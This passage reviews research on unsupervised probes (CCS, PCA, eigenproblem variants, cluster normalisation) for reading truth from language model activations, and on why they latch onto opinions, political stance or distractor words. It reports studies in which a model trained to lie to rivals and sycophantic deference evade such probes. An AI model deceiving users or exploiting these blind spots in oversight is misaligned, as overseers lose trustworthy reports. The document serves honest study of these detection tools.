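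### Political statements without a character

Alice's opinion follows from a description of her, but a model can also associate opinions with a text when the prompt describes nobody. Varma gave Filan the example of a statement that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not. After processing it, a model may adjust its predictions to the kind of document in which people say such things. If the next statement is false but Republicans also believe it, it is unclear whether its falsehood or Republicans' agreement with it will be more salient.

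Canavan and colleagues tested something close to this with LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for its political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. They used Llama 3.1 8B again and wrote two prompts for the same statements. One contains the claim that the statement is politically left-wing, and the other contains the claim that it is factually correct.

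When the prompt asked about political stance, all the methods agreed more with the stance labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. When it asked about correctness, almost all of them still agreed more with the stance labels. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components. A method that follows stance would group a false left-wing statement with a true left-wing one, even though the prompt asks whether they are correct.

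As in the company experiment, a property of the text displaces the answer to the question. Here it does so completely, whereas in that experiment it only reversed the answers on one topic. Stance and correctness are uncorrelated, so a method that followed stance perfectly would get about half the correctness questions right. Without stance labels, that result would look like an ordinary failure.

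The experiment is also less artificial than the one with Alice, because nobody inserted an opinion and politicians' statements naturally have both properties. But it is harder to say whose opinion a method returns, if it returns one at all. The method's output might depend on whether people on the left would agree with the statement, which would be a kind of implied opinion. Or it might depend only on the subject and wording, since some issues come up more often on one side of politics.

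Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient to the model than correctness. The result could also occur because correctness is harder to judge. A model can often recognise a statement's political leaning from its wording, but it may need to know a particular budget figure or voting record to judge whether the statement is correct. If Llama 3.1 8B lacks that knowledge, the method has no strong correctness feature to find, and its failure is weak evidence of how it would choose between an opinion and something the model knows.

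Their second dataset, Civil Comments, is less open to this objection. It contains reader comments from a news site, labeled for several kinds of incivility. The researchers again used two prompts, one stating that a comment is toxic and the other that it is sexually explicit. Judging explicitness requires no special knowledge, but with the explicitness prompt, nearly every method's results matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

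The exception this time was bootstrapped prompting. The model labels some examples, receives them with its own labels in the next prompt, and repeats this several times. This method had failed on LIAR, so neither exception worked on both datasets. Its failure there also shows that the problem isn't limited to methods that probe activations, since bootstrapped prompting uses the model's written answers.

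In Civil Comments, unlike in LIAR, one comment can easily be both toxic and sexually explicit. Where the two labels coincide, a method that follows explicitness will also agree with the toxicity labels, so similar agreement with both is hard to interpret. Cases where a method agreed clearly more with the toxicity labels are stronger evidence that these methods can miss what the prompt asks for even when the question is easy.

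## Why do identical training runs return different answers?

In the company experiment, some CCS runs on Chinchilla returned Alice's answers and others the correct ones, although the runs differed only in their seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Many probes can have a low CCS loss, and the seed influences which one training produces.

Runs with different seeds also gave different answers when Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" to Chinchilla's prompts, but not when the prompt stated Alice's opinion about a film review. The seed's effect therefore ranges from large to almost none, depending on the data.

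### What the seed changes

In CCS, the seed sets the probe's starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues drew each of the $m$ weights from a bell-shaped distribution around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the weight vector had a length of about one. Nothing else in their CCS training was random, because each training step used all the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also started with a random direction, but with a length of exactly one.

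In k-means, the seed sets the two starting centres, which can also change the result. Leaving out the two entries that are always zero, the differences in the earlier four-number example are (6, 2), (6, −2), (−6, 2) and (−6, −2). The first number depends on Alice's opinion and the second on the correct answer. If the centres start at (6, 2) and (6, −2), each point is nearer to the centre that shares its second number, so the centres move to (0, 2) and (0, −2) and stay there. K-means has then sorted the questions by the correct answer, even though sorting them by Alice's opinion would give tighter groups. If the centres start at (6, 2) and (−6, 2), it sorts by her opinion.

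The seed barely affects PCA, because a given set of differences has only one direction of greatest variance unless two directions tie. Farquhar and colleagues approximated this direction with a randomized solver, but the randomness should matter little when one direction clearly has the most variance. On Chinchilla's layer 30, they found that PCA and k-means varied less between seeds than CCS did.

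### How two starts lead to two answers

The four-number example also shows how the starting weights can decide the outcome in CCS. Let $t$ be the correct answer and $a$ Alice's answer, each +1 or −1, and let $k$ be the strength of the feature for her answer relative to the one for truth. (It was 3 in the original example.) Suppose the probe has a weight $w_t$ for truth and $w_a$ for Alice, and ignores everything else. Its total for the text ending in "positive" is

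$$z = w_t\,t + k\,w_a\,a$$

and its total for the text ending in "negative" is $-z$. The two outputs always add up to one, so only the confidence loss matters. It falls as $z$ moves away from zero in either direction.

When Alice is right, $z$ equals $t(w_t + k w_a)$. When she is wrong, it equals $t(w_t - k w_a)$. Training pushes both expressions in brackets away from zero, where the loss peaks, so if the training steps are small, each expression keeps the sign it started with. The probe sorts every question by the correct answer if the two signs are the same, and by Alice's answer if they differ.

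The signs are the same exactly when $|w_t|$ is larger than $k|w_a|$ at the start. If the two features are equally strong, each run therefore ends up with whichever feature had the larger starting weight, and half the runs follow Alice. More generally, the share of runs that follow her is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$$

which is about 80% for $k = 3$. A more salient feature wins more often, but not every time.

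This may explain the company experiment, where PCA mostly found the correct answer while CCS was split. The same formula applies if $a$ is the answer given by the Alice who avoids companies and half the texts are about companies. With $k = 0.85$, truth has the larger variance, so PCA always returns the correct answer. CCS returns Alice's answer in about 45% of runs.

Real training probably favours salient features more than the example does. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, CCS returned it with little sign of a split between runs. In the example, her opinion would have to be about 30 times as strong as truth for 98% of runs to return it. That ratio seems too high, since the correct answer was still visible in a plot of the three largest principal components.

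### A mean that describes no probe

Suppose, as an illustration, that 24 of 50 probes score 5% on companies and the other 26 score 95%. Their mean accuracy is

$$\frac{24 \times 5 + 26 \times 95}{50} = 51.8\%$$

None of the probes performs at chance, although their mean accuracy is close to it. The first 24 match Alice's opinion on almost every company, and the other 26 are almost always right. The median isn't a much better summary, because it is 95% here but would drop to 5% if two more probes had matched Alice's opinion.

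The standard deviation of 45 percentage points in this illustration is at least a warning, since probes that guessed independently on 400 questions would have a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points. But a large standard deviation doesn't show whether the runs form two groups or spread evenly over a wide range. Readers need to see the individual runs to tell, or a plot of how many runs reached each accuracy, which is how Farquhar and colleagues presented their results.

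### Which run do researchers report?

Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Choosing by loss requires no labels, and it suits someone who needs a single probe and worries that some runs will get stuck. They also used the loss to choose between a model's encoder and decoder. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their runs because they wanted to know how robust the methods were.

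Choosing by loss is still common practice. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for detecting false answers from language models. For CCS, they trained ten probes from random starts, kept the one with the lowest loss, and used labels only to orient it. CCS did poorly, averaging 56.67 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 75.45 for MIND, a classifier trained on labels. The score is the percentage chance that a method rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50. The benchmark lists one CCS score per model and dataset, so readers can't tell whether the other nine probes would have done better or given different answers.

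A reader who sees only the probe selected from several runs can't tell whether the runs split. If each run has a 45% chance of following Alice, ten runs will produce at least one probe that follows her and one that doesn't 99.7% of the time.

### Does the lowest loss pick out truth?

A run can go wrong by getting stuck at a high loss, or by reaching a low loss with the wrong feature. Choosing the run with the lowest loss helps only with the first problem. The theorems discussed earlier show that a probe for any yes/no property can reach as low a loss as a probe for truth, if the activations let the probe express that property.

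In the simple example, the stronger feature also tends to have the lower loss. With $k = 3$, about 20% of runs find truth, but the run with the lowest loss out of ten will usually follow Alice. With $k = 0.85$, it will tend to find truth. Choosing runs by loss therefore makes CCS more predictable, mainly by making it behave more like PCA.

Results for UnifiedQA suggest that the loss is an unreliable guide in practice too. Burns and colleagues chose its encoder over its decoder because the encoder generally gave a lower loss. This was a reasonable choice on their datasets, where accuracy was 82.1% with the encoder and 81.0% with the decoder. But on the five datasets Fry and colleagues used, CCS did much better with the decoder.

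Several different probes can have both low loss and high accuracy. Roger constructed such probes in a 2023 post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. The differences between them may be harmless, but two probes that are each right on 90% of questions can disagree on up to 20% of them. If people can't answer the questions themselves, they won't know which probe to believe.

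### How much do runs vary on ordinary data?

The split results so far come from prompts that researchers designed to distract the probes. Schouten and Bloem measured the effect of the seed without adding a distraction. They trained CCS on nine datasets with 30 seeds each, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. These are the mean accuracies and standard deviations, in per cent, for activations from the answer and from the full stop after it:

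| Dataset | Answer | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Locations of cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

The seed hardly matters in the first four rows. It matters most for EntailmentBank, SNLI and RTE, which test whether one statement follows from others, and for COPA, whose questions are about causes and effects. These datasets also have the lowest average accuracies when the activations come from the answer.

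Schouten and Bloem also give the lowest, median and highest accuracy over 30 seeds. For SNLI, using the answer, these are 49%, 86% and 90%. The median is much higher than the mean of 71% in the table, as it would be if most runs did well and the rest did badly. But the two sets of figures seem to come from different training runs, because the lowest accuracy for EntailmentBank is 84%, while the mean in the table is 79%. Either some setting changed, or even 30 seeds are too few to measure the spread reliably.

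### Replacing training with an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem propose calculating the probe's direction without a random start. They aim for relative contrast consistency, their term for the earlier criterion that the sum of the two halves should be small compared with the halves themselves.

The calculation uses two matrices, $X^+$ and $X^-$. Each has one row per question, containing the normalised activations for one half of that question's contrast pair. From these, Schouten and Bloem form a sum and a difference:

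$$C = X^+ + X^-, \qquad D = X^+ - X^-$$

The sum $C$ keeps what the halves have in common, and the difference $D$ keeps what distinguishes them. For a direction $u$ of length one, $\|Du\|^2$ is the total of the squared differences along $u$. Subtracting the squared sizes of the halves themselves gives

$$\|Du\|^2 - \|X^+u\|^2 - \|X^-u\|^2 = -2\sum_i \left(u \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+)\right)\left(u \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right)$$

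This quantity is large when the halves lie far from zero on opposite sides, close to zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they lie on the same side. It is the "consistency" part of the variance that PCA maximises, except that it is a total instead of an average. The method drops the "confidence" part.

Finding the direction that makes this quantity largest is an eigenproblem:

$$-\left(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\right)u = \lambda u$$

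The solutions $u$ are called eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. Here, $\lambda$ also equals the quantity above, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the best direction for the probe. Starting from $C$ instead of $D$ gives the same directions in the opposite order. Standard software computes all the eigenvectors without starting weights.

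This version is called difference-relative contrast (DRC). A second version, ratio-relative contrast (RRC), divides instead of subtracting:

$$\frac{\|Du\|^2}{\|X^+u\|^2 + \|X^-u\|^2}$$

The ratio is 2 if the halves are exact opposites, about 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

On the first five datasets in the table above, both versions came within two percentage points of the median CCS probe. This includes the three cases where PCA was close to guessing on activations from the full stop. There, DRC reached 93% on comparisons, 99% on cities and 93% on Amazon reviews. The remaining datasets gave these accuracies, in per cent:

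| Dataset and token | CCS, lowest | CCS, median | CCS, highest | PCA | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, answer | 84 | 86 | 87 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| SNLI, full stop | 81 | 85 | 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| COPA, full stop | 47 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
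| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| RTE, full stop | 45 | 57 | 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

DRC and RRC do better than the worst CCS runs but worse than the best ones. On SNLI with the answer token, the median CCS probe beats both. On COPA and RTE, DRC and RRC do little or no better than guessing, so CCS's random start can't have been the only problem on those datasets.

### What the eigenvalues show

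Unlike a CCS probe, the eigenproblem gives a list of directions, each scored by its eigenvalue. If the two halves of the pairs differ in only one important way, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this for Amazon reviews, but for SNLI many eigenvalues were of similar size, and for COPA the first two stood out. In general, the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS depended more on the seed. They concluded that CCS is unreliable on these datasets because the contrast pairs don't isolate a single feature.

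In COPA, the competing feature was mostly whether an answer was unpleasant. Schouten and Bloem found this by looking at the questions with the most extreme values along the first eigenvector. One question says that a host served dinner to his guests and asks which effect is more likely, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The text that chose the hungry guests had a value of 3.2, and the text that chose the gracious guests had a value of −2.3. Values were close to zero for some questions where neither answer was clearly more unpleasant, such as whether pressing a car's gas pedal makes it accelerate or makes its door open.

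The second eigenvector was correct 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best CCS probe. The activations therefore contained information about the correct answer, but the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant answers was stronger. Nobody had added this distraction to the prompts. However, the sentiment explanation is based on reading examples, and the 70% figure required labels.

Schouten and Bloem also used the method to deliberately look for several features. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements with the right country from those with the wrong one, regardless of negation, and the third separated statements with a negation from those without. Each of these properties is the XOR of the other two, so any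 two determine the third, yet the model represented all three along separate directions.

### Can a repeatable method still return an opinion?

The eigenproblem gives the same answer every time for the same activations, but that answer need not be the truth. In the original four-number example, with $k = 3$, the scores per question are:

| Entry | Sum of the halves | Difference | DRC score | RRC ratio |
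|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's opinion | $2a$ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Appended answer matches Alice's | 0 | $6a$ | 18 | 2 |
| Appended answer is correct | 0 | $2t$ | 2 | 2 |

DRC picks the match with Alice because it is more salient, just as PCA does. RRC ignores salience, so truth, the match with Alice, and any mixture of the two directions all have a ratio of 2. In real data, small chance differences would determine which direction comes first. Removing the random start therefore produces either the more salient feature or a tie.

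A repeatable method can even make the problem harder to notice. On the IMDb reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added, PCA reliably found the extra word. The CCS runs disagreed, which could have alerted a researcher without labels that the activations contained more than one suitable feature. With DRC, a large second eigenvalue can be a sign of the same problem, but only if somebody checks it. The eigenvalues don't show which direction is truth and which is an opinion, so somebody still has to read examples or supply labels, as Schouten and Bloem did for COPA.

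## Can the unwanted opinion be filtered out?

The simplest way to stop a probe from returning Alice's opinion is to delete that opinion from the prompt. This works only if somebody has noticed the opinion and can remove it without changing the question. Researchers have therefore tried to weaken unwanted features without first identifying them, by changing how they normalise the activations, rewording the prompt, combining many probes and adding some labels. Several of these methods help on some datasets, but none has worked reliably without labels for the questions at issue.

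### Normalising similar questions together

Alice's opinion survives ordinary normalisation because it varies between questions. Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation, which sorts the questions into groups within which her opinion should hardly vary and then normalises each group separately:

1. For each question, average the activations for the two halves of the contrast pair.
2. Group questions with similar averages, using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of points.
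3. Within each group, normalise the texts ending in "positive" and those ending in "negative" separately.
4. Put the groups back together and train CCS or the PCA method as usual.

Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN finds the number of clusters itself, so researchers don't need to know how many distracting features there are. Laurito and colleagues only set a minimum cluster size of five.

The averaging in the first step is meant to hide truth from the clustering algorithm. In the earlier four-number example, the activations are $(s, a, 3sa, st)$, where $s$ is the appended answer, $a$ Alice's opinion and $t$ the actual sentiment. The two halves are $(1, a, 3a, t)$ and $(-1, a, -3a, -t)$, so their average is

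$$(0,\; a,\; 0,\; 0)$$

Exactly one of the two appended answers is correct, so the last entry has opposite signs in the two halves and cancels. Alice's opinion is the same in both halves, so it remains, and the algorithm can sort the questions only by her opinion.

In the group where she thinks the review is positive, $a = 1$. If half of these reviews really are positive, the texts ending in "positive" average $(1, 1, 3, 0)$ and those ending in "negative" average $(-1, 1, -3, 0)$. Subtracting these averages leaves $(0, 0, 0, t)$ and $(0, 0, 0, -t)$. The other group gives the same result, so truth is now the only thing a probe can find.

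### How well does it work?

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B, training on 70% of the reviews and testing on the rest. They used ordinary normalisation for the test reviews because they wanted a probe that would also work on questions outside the original clusters. This makes the test harder, since the distracting feature is still present in the test data. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

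| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 |

A supervised probe reached 94% with the random words and 85% with the stated opinion. With the random words, cluster normalisation therefore closed 59% of the gap to the supervised probe for CCS and 70% for PCA. In a plot of the principal components, the first component separated the reviews by random word under ordinary normalisation and by sentiment under cluster normalisation.

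The stated-opinion results are harder to interpret. CCS improved by 21 points, which Laurito and colleagues attribute to removing Alice's opinion. But they report that only a few of the original CCS probes on Mistral-7B had tracked her opinion. Most of the others must have tracked something that had little to do with sentiment, so cluster normalisation may have helped by removing that instead. PCA was already at 68%, which suggests that her opinion wasn't the largest source of variation in this model. Comparing the clusters with Alice's opinions would show whether the algorithm had grouped the reviews by her view.

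Laurito and colleagues repeated both tests on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, at four depths in each model. Cluster normalisation usually helped with the random words. It also tended to help with the stated opinion, but less. In the stated-opinion test, however, it lowered Phi-2's accuracy. They suggest this may be because Phi-2 is less capable than the other models.

Canavan and colleagues later tested cluster normalisation on harder questions, the maths problems with a professor's answer, using Llama 3.1 8B. Neither CCS nor PCA became appreciably more accurate. One possible reason is that the clusters didn't match the professor's opinion. "Banana" at the very end of a text is easy to detect in the activations, but an algorithm could group the maths problems by the professor's opinion only if their average activations differed clearly depending on which solution his answer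 supports. They might differ much more by the type of problem.

### When clustering removes the wrong thing

Cluster normalisation assumes that the average of the two halves contains no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues list this as a limitation, although they say the assumption seems to hold in practice. It is easy to imagine it failing for film reviews. The review is the same in both halves, so a model could represent its sentiment in the same way in both, whatever answer follows. Adding such an entry to the example changes the average to

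$$(0,\; a,\; 0,\; 0,\; t)$$

If this new entry varies much more than Alice's opinion, the algorithm will group the reviews by sentiment. Within each group, the right answer is always the same, so subtracting the averages removes truth and keeps the match with Alice. The gains on Mistral-7B show that this can't have happened in every case, but it might explain part of the remaining gap to the supervised probe.

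The method should also work less well if Alice is a good judge. Her opinions in the experiment are random, so each group has about as many positive reviews as negative ones. If she were right 90% of the time, each group would be mostly positive or mostly negative, and normalising it would remove most of the variance due to truth. If she were always right, it would remove all of it. Real experts are usually right, so filtering out their opinions this way also removes some of the truth.

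An implied opinion is even harder to filter out. The Alice who avoids companies answers $ct$, where $c$ is −1 for companies and +1 for other topics. Even if clustering separated companies from everything else, normalisation wouldn't remove her opinion, because her answer still varies within each group depending on which choice is correct. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method keeps features that combine a distracting property with truth, as her implied opinion does. They couldn't test this on the company questions, because none of their CCS probes had followed Alice in the first place.

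### Can a better prompt help?

The prompt can make truth more prominent rather than making the opinion less prominent. Farquhar and colleagues tried three wordings on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that tempt people and language models to repeat common misconceptions. The default prompt gives a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt begins with instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt presents these as instructions given to a Professor Smith. The researchers took this text unchanged from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it improved models' written answers.

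On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and higher with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. True and false answers also formed clearer groups in the activations. The differences were less consistent on the other models, and accuracy mostly stayed at chance on T5-11B.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions, since they don't change the facts. But the instructions arguably clarify the question, because on a dataset full of myths and sayings, "true" can mean either literally true or what people usually say. Laurito and colleagues found many ambiguous questions when they inspected TruthfulQA, and their results on it varied too much between probes to support a conclusion.

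They therefore ran the same comparison on CommonClaim, another dataset with many deliberately misleading questions. For Mistral-7B, they report these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| PCA, either normalisation | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
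| The model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The supervised probe did equally well with every wording, so the activations apparently contained roughly as much information about the right answers each time. The wording must have changed how easily an unsupervised method could find that information. For PCA, the literal instructions worked as well as the professor prompt, so the improvement didn't depend on naming a character.

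Cluster normalisation made almost no difference here because, according to Laurito and colleagues, these prompts contain no distracting feature to remove. They ran the experiment partly to show the limits of their method, which they say doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Choosing the best wording is hard without the correct answers to the test questions, which Farquhar and colleagues had. The model's own answers would have been a poor guide, since on Mistral-7B they became less accurate with the professor prompt while both unsupervised methods improved. The CCS loss isn't a safe guide either, because it can be as low for a probe that follows an opinion as for one that follows the truth.

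Choosing between wordings takes far fewer labels than training a probe from scratch. If one wording gives a probe that is 66% accurate and another gives one that is 79% accurate, 100 labelled questions would identify the better wording about 98% of the time, assuming the two probes make their mistakes independently. But the labelled questions have to be like the ones the probe will be used on, and no one has labels for questions that people can't answer.

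Researchers could avoid choosing a single wording by training on several together, as the original CCS experiments did. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two approaches on their three main datasets and saw no major effect. Asking more directly doesn't always help either, since most methods followed political stance on the LIAR dataset even when the prompt was about correctness.

### Combining many probes

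If the most salient feature is an opinion, truth might be the second or tenth most salient. Canavan and colleagues therefore added up the scores from up to 256 directions, using either random directions or the leading principal components.

One method combines the directions without using labels. It compares each direction in turn with the combination so far. If the two give the same answer on more than half of the training questions, the method adds the new direction's scores to the combination, and otherwise it subtracts them. Without this step, directions with opposite orientations would cancel out.

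However, agreement between probes is weak evidence of truth. In the four-number example, about 80% of random directions sort the reviews by Alice's opinion. An ensemble that rewards agreement will tend to reinforce her opinion, because most of its probes sort by it.

Canavan and colleagues saw something similar in bootstrapped prompting, which they used as a lower-compute substitute for Wen and colleagues' label-free algorithm. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

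Ensembles clearly succeeded only on LIAR, where combinations of principal components avoided following political stance. They had no such success on the news comments. Canavan and colleagues write that ensembles improve performance "occasionally (but not reliably)".

They also rescaled every direction's scores to have the same variance, so that a few high-variance directions wouldn't dominate the total. This made the ensembles worse on the maths problems with a professor's answer, though it seems sensible if the opinion is influential because of its high variance.

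### Adding labels from easy questions

People can usually label easy questions even when they can't label hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried three ways of using labels for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. They trained an ordinary supervised probe on the easy statements alone, trained another probe to jointly lower the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy statements, and used the easy statements to weight the directions in an ensemble.

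For the ensembles, they measured each direction's AUROC on the easy statements. This is the probability that a direction gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A direction's weight is then proportional to

$$e^{(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)/0.1}$$

A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets about 55 times as much weight as one with an AUROC of 0.5. But if only one direction in an ensemble of 128 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, that direction gets only about 30% of the total weight.

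Easy labels helped most on a task with no opinion in it, recognising malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or more of the training sequences were safe, the supervised number probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method got above 0.75. The number probe has an advantage here because the mix of safe and malicious commands can't affect its training. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 0.67.

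Training on easy labels did not solve the problem of competing features. On LIAR, the number probe's predictions matched political stance more closely than factual correctness, although its training data contained no politics. The direction it learned must have overlapped with the model's representation of stance. Combining easy labels with the CCS loss didn't prevent this either.

The combined method will probably struggle with opinions. The number statements mention no professor, so the supervised loss doesn't change if the probe also gives weight to agreement with a professor, but the CCS loss on the hard questions rewards that weight. The supervised loss would penalize it only if the easy questions included an opinion that is sometimes wrong.

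Two studies from 2026 show more generally that a probe trained on labels from one kind of text may fail on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on the simplest factual statements, and from layer 4 onwards they were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). This would happen if the probes detected whether the facts in a sentence belong together and ignored "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so a researcher who judged layers only by accuracy on the simplest statements could pick a bad one.

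*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on sycophantic answers were nearly perfect on their own data but did not transfer to five other types of truth. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so that model does have a direction that works generally, but the researchers used labels for every type of data to find it.

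### Labels where truth and opinion differ

A more direct approach is to include labelled examples where the truth and the competing answer disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests this in a game where the prompt tells a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the correct number and a rival the opposite one.

The game has the same structure as the company experiment. The true answer and the expected answer are identical with allies and opposite with rivals, much as the correct answer and Alice's are identical on every topic except companies. A supervised probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether the researcher wants to detect the true answer or the expected one, so the labels can't determine which the probe will detect with rivals.

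Jayabahu used reward training to teach Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model then lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on cases with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 when used to detect the truth in cases with rivals, so it ranked nearly every case the wrong way round. A probe trained on labelled examples with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

Jayabahu points out that the comparison isn't entirely fair because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. That probe may also just be detecting a stored copy of the secret number, since the prompt states it. Ambiguous labels don't always lead to the wrong feature. On two other models that always gave rivals the same answer, the probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

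For the company questions, this remedy would mean adding labelled texts about companies. A supervised probe could then no longer fit the labels by following Alice's opinion. The experiment didn't involve CCS or PCA. The remedy also requires correct labels on the topic where the opinion is misleading, and unsupervised methods were supposed to make such labels unnecessary.

Labels for the opinion itself are often much easier to get, because a researcher can see which answer the professor gave without solving the maths problem. A researcher who knows about the opinion could skip the clustering algorithm and normalise the problems separately according to which solution the professor supports. In the four-number example, this removes the opinion even if the averages contain other, more prominent features. Normalising this way would still weaken the truth feature if the professor were usually right.

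*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) gives some evidence that opinions and truth are separate enough for such targeted removal. The researchers found one direction associated with truthful answers and another, only partly overlapping, associated with giving in to a user. They then shifted Gemma-3's activations along each. Shifting along the truthful direction made the model's answers more accurate but hardly affected how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Shifting along the sycophancy direction made it abandon correct answers much less often, with little effect on accuracy. However, the experiment changed what a model wrote and did not test unsupervised probes, and the researchers already knew which kind of deference to look for.

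## Can these methods show what the model itself thinks?

Even if one of these remedies worked, and a probe was unaffected by Alice's opinion and matched the dataset's labels on every question, it might not be detecting the model's own view. A well-informed reader would give the same answers, and a language model may well represent what such a reader would say. The model's view and the reader's could differ on exactly the questions that people can't answer.

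### How many candidates are there?

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns hoped that only a few features in a model would look like truth, so researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge.

They doubt the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the Internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own.

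A stricter test of consistency wouldn't obviously help. For example, researchers could require that a probe never give "Rex is a dog" a higher probability than "Rex is an animal". This would probably rule out a probe that detects "Banana", but not one that tracks a person with coherent but mistaken beliefs. An anti-capitalist and a free-market economist disagree about companies, but both know that dogs are animals, so a probe that tracks either one's beliefs could pass the test.

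No experiment so far has counted the candidates. The eigenvalues that Schouten and Bloem calculated come closest to a count, and they suggest that the number depends on the data, but a direction isn't necessarily anyone's belief.

Even a short list helps only if researchers can tell its entries apart. They can't use questions with known answers to separate probes that disagree only about open questions, such as whether a new drug is safe. Picking the most accurate probe could also be a mistake, because it might track the view of an expert the model represents, which can be more accurate than the model's own view.

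### Does an untuned model have a view at all?

One reader of the paper objected online that Chinchilla may have no opinions of its own to find. Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict text. The reader argued that it has learned to simulate the people who write text and has no view beyond those simulations. The closest thing would be a sort of average human opinion, which the model might compute about halfway through its layers and then adjust to fit the writer it is simulating. Further training as an assistant might produce one steady character with views, which a base model would lack.

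The answer depends partly on what "view" means. A base model can have views if a view is just stored information that leads to successful predictions. If a view is instead a position that stays the same whoever is speaking, researchers can look for it by changing the speaker and checking what stays the same in the activations. Several experiments have done roughly this, mostly using labeled data.

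### Noor and the oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories in which a character may or may not notice a change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk to the end of the story, which gives four cases:

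| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They recorded the output of each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token. For each head, they trained one supervised probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character believed it. The truth probes were accurate for many heads outside the first layers. The belief probes did no better than guessing for most heads, but their accuracy was above 80% for some heads in the middle layers.

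The table suggests that the character's belief is harder to read because it is an XOR of whether the statement is true and whether the character missed the change. The implied opinion of the Alice who avoids companies is also an XOR.

Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations to see whether these representations affect the model's answers. Normally, Mistral answered 95% of questions about a character's belief correctly when she had seen the change, but only 33% when she hadn't. Shifting the activations in the direction for false statements that the character believes raised accuracy to 66% when she hadn't seen the change, and lowered it to 85% when she had. A shift in a random direction left the 33% figure unchanged. The model therefore seems to use something along the false-belief direction when it answers.

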